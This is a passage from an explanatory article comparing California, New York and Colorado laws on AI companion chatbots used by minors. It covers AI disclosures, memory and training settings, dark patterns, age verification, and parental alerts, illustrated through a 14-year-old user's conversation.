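SB 243's rules for minors seem to end six months before the new notice and default settings start. The text gives no separate date for removing the old rules, so they apparently end when the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. During those six months, a company would still have to disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, but it would have no specific duty to give a 14-year-old any reminders.

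SB 1119 requires companies to write disclosures to children in "clear, age-appropriate language" and present them so that a child can reasonably be expected to notice and understand them. Companies must also word and format the notice that the chatbot is an AI to suit a child, and repeat it periodically during long conversations. The law doesn't specify how often to repeat the notice or what reading level to use.

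By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies have to test their design with representative samples of children and parents. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring evidence of understanding. But the tests measure whether people can find and use the safety features, so a design could pass even if the children who found the memory switch didn't know what memory was.

Some of the new rules also address free choice. The chatbot mustn't claim to feel emotions, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discourage her from taking breaks. The controls the law requires also mustn't use dark patterns, which are designs that substantially undermine a user's ability to choose. It isn't clear that the ban would cover a manipulative request for permission to train, because the law doesn't list a training switch among those controls.

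The law is more careful about confidentiality than a simple duty to tell parents would be. If the company finds a credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it can alert a linked parent or connect the child with a crisis line. It must not alert a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it is notifying a parent.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, business groups found the bill too prescriptive and one startup group complained about the cost, while some children's and privacy organizations wanted it to be stronger.

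### New York's ban and Colorado's draft rules

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's first companion law requires a notice at the start of a session as well as the three-hourly reminders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve types of "unsafe" features that companies mustn't offer to minors. For example, the chatbot can't suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, flatter the user, present personal opinions, or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. The rules apply even if a parent gives permission, and a contract can't waive them. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

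S9051B bans outputs that could deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", but it doesn't require any new explanation. The minors it protects include "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company can't defend a misleading reply by arguing that a sensible teenager would have seen through it.

The wording may also prohibit some good replies. The chatbot can't ask unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct answer. If the girl asks for help with an essay and mentions that she has been crying, it is unclear whether the chatbot may ask if she is all right. Justine Gluck, quoted in Levy's (2026) *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, sees a general problem in distinguishing ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. The Business Council objects more broadly in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill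 would effectively shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools.

A company has to establish that users are adults before offering them these features. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the company must offer several ways to verify age, including one that doesn't need a government ID, and delete the age data afterward.

Colorado's chatbot law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the law didn't require detailed rules, but the office thought companies needed them. The August 2026 draft would require notices to be understandable given the user's "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" and written in plain language without legal or technical jargon, which suits the 14-year-old well. Notices would also have to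 be accurate and readable on a small screen.

Minors would see a permanent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, in letters at least as large as the biggest text on the screen. For voice products, the draft replaces the label with spoken reminders at reasonable intervals. To judge whether the intervals are reasonable, the state would consider whether the company had tested whether users understood they were talking to an AI. Evidence of understanding would therefore be useful to a company but not compulsory, and it would count only for voice products and only for the fact that the chatbot is an AI.

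The draft may change. Colorado published a revised version on 6 October, and the final rules were still pending when the state held its hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least twelve months to comply after publication.

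### One conversation in three states

The three states each give a different answer about who decides. Suppose the girl tells the assistant on Monday about the fight with her mother, and on Wednesday wants to continue without explaining everything again.

| State | Can the assistant use Monday's chat on Wednesday? | Can the company train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (August draft) | Only if someone turns memory on. She can do it herself. | Only if someone turns training on. She can do that too. |
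| California (from July 2027) | Only if a parent with a linked account turns memory on. | Probably not, though the law doesn't mention training by name. |
| New York (from January 2027) | No, even if she and her mother both want it. | S9051B has no direct rule on this. |

Colorado's draft comes closest to letting teenagers decide. Their settings would be protective by default, but they could change them. Parents would also get tools to manage these settings, and the draft leaves unclear whose choice applies when a parent and teenager disagree.

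California's rule may be stricter than necessary for schoolwork. For users 16 and older, saving old chats so that they can continue them later doesn't count as memory, provided the company doesn't build a lasting profile from them. The law has no such exception for younger users, so a 14-year-old might need her mother's help just to reopen last week's chemistry notes.

California's law lets companies use a child's data only as far as necessary to provide or maintain what she asked for, keep the service safe, or meet legal obligations. A company might argue that training on her chats "maintains" the assistant, but it can presumably keep her homework assistant running without them. On that reading, her "yes" wouldn't make the training lawful, because the limit has no exception for consent. The company would then be using the screen she tapped to request permission for something it couldn't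 lawfully do.

New York's rule on memory applies to anything personal she wrote in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. On Wednesday she would have to tell the whole story again, which is tiresome, but she could also leave some of it out.
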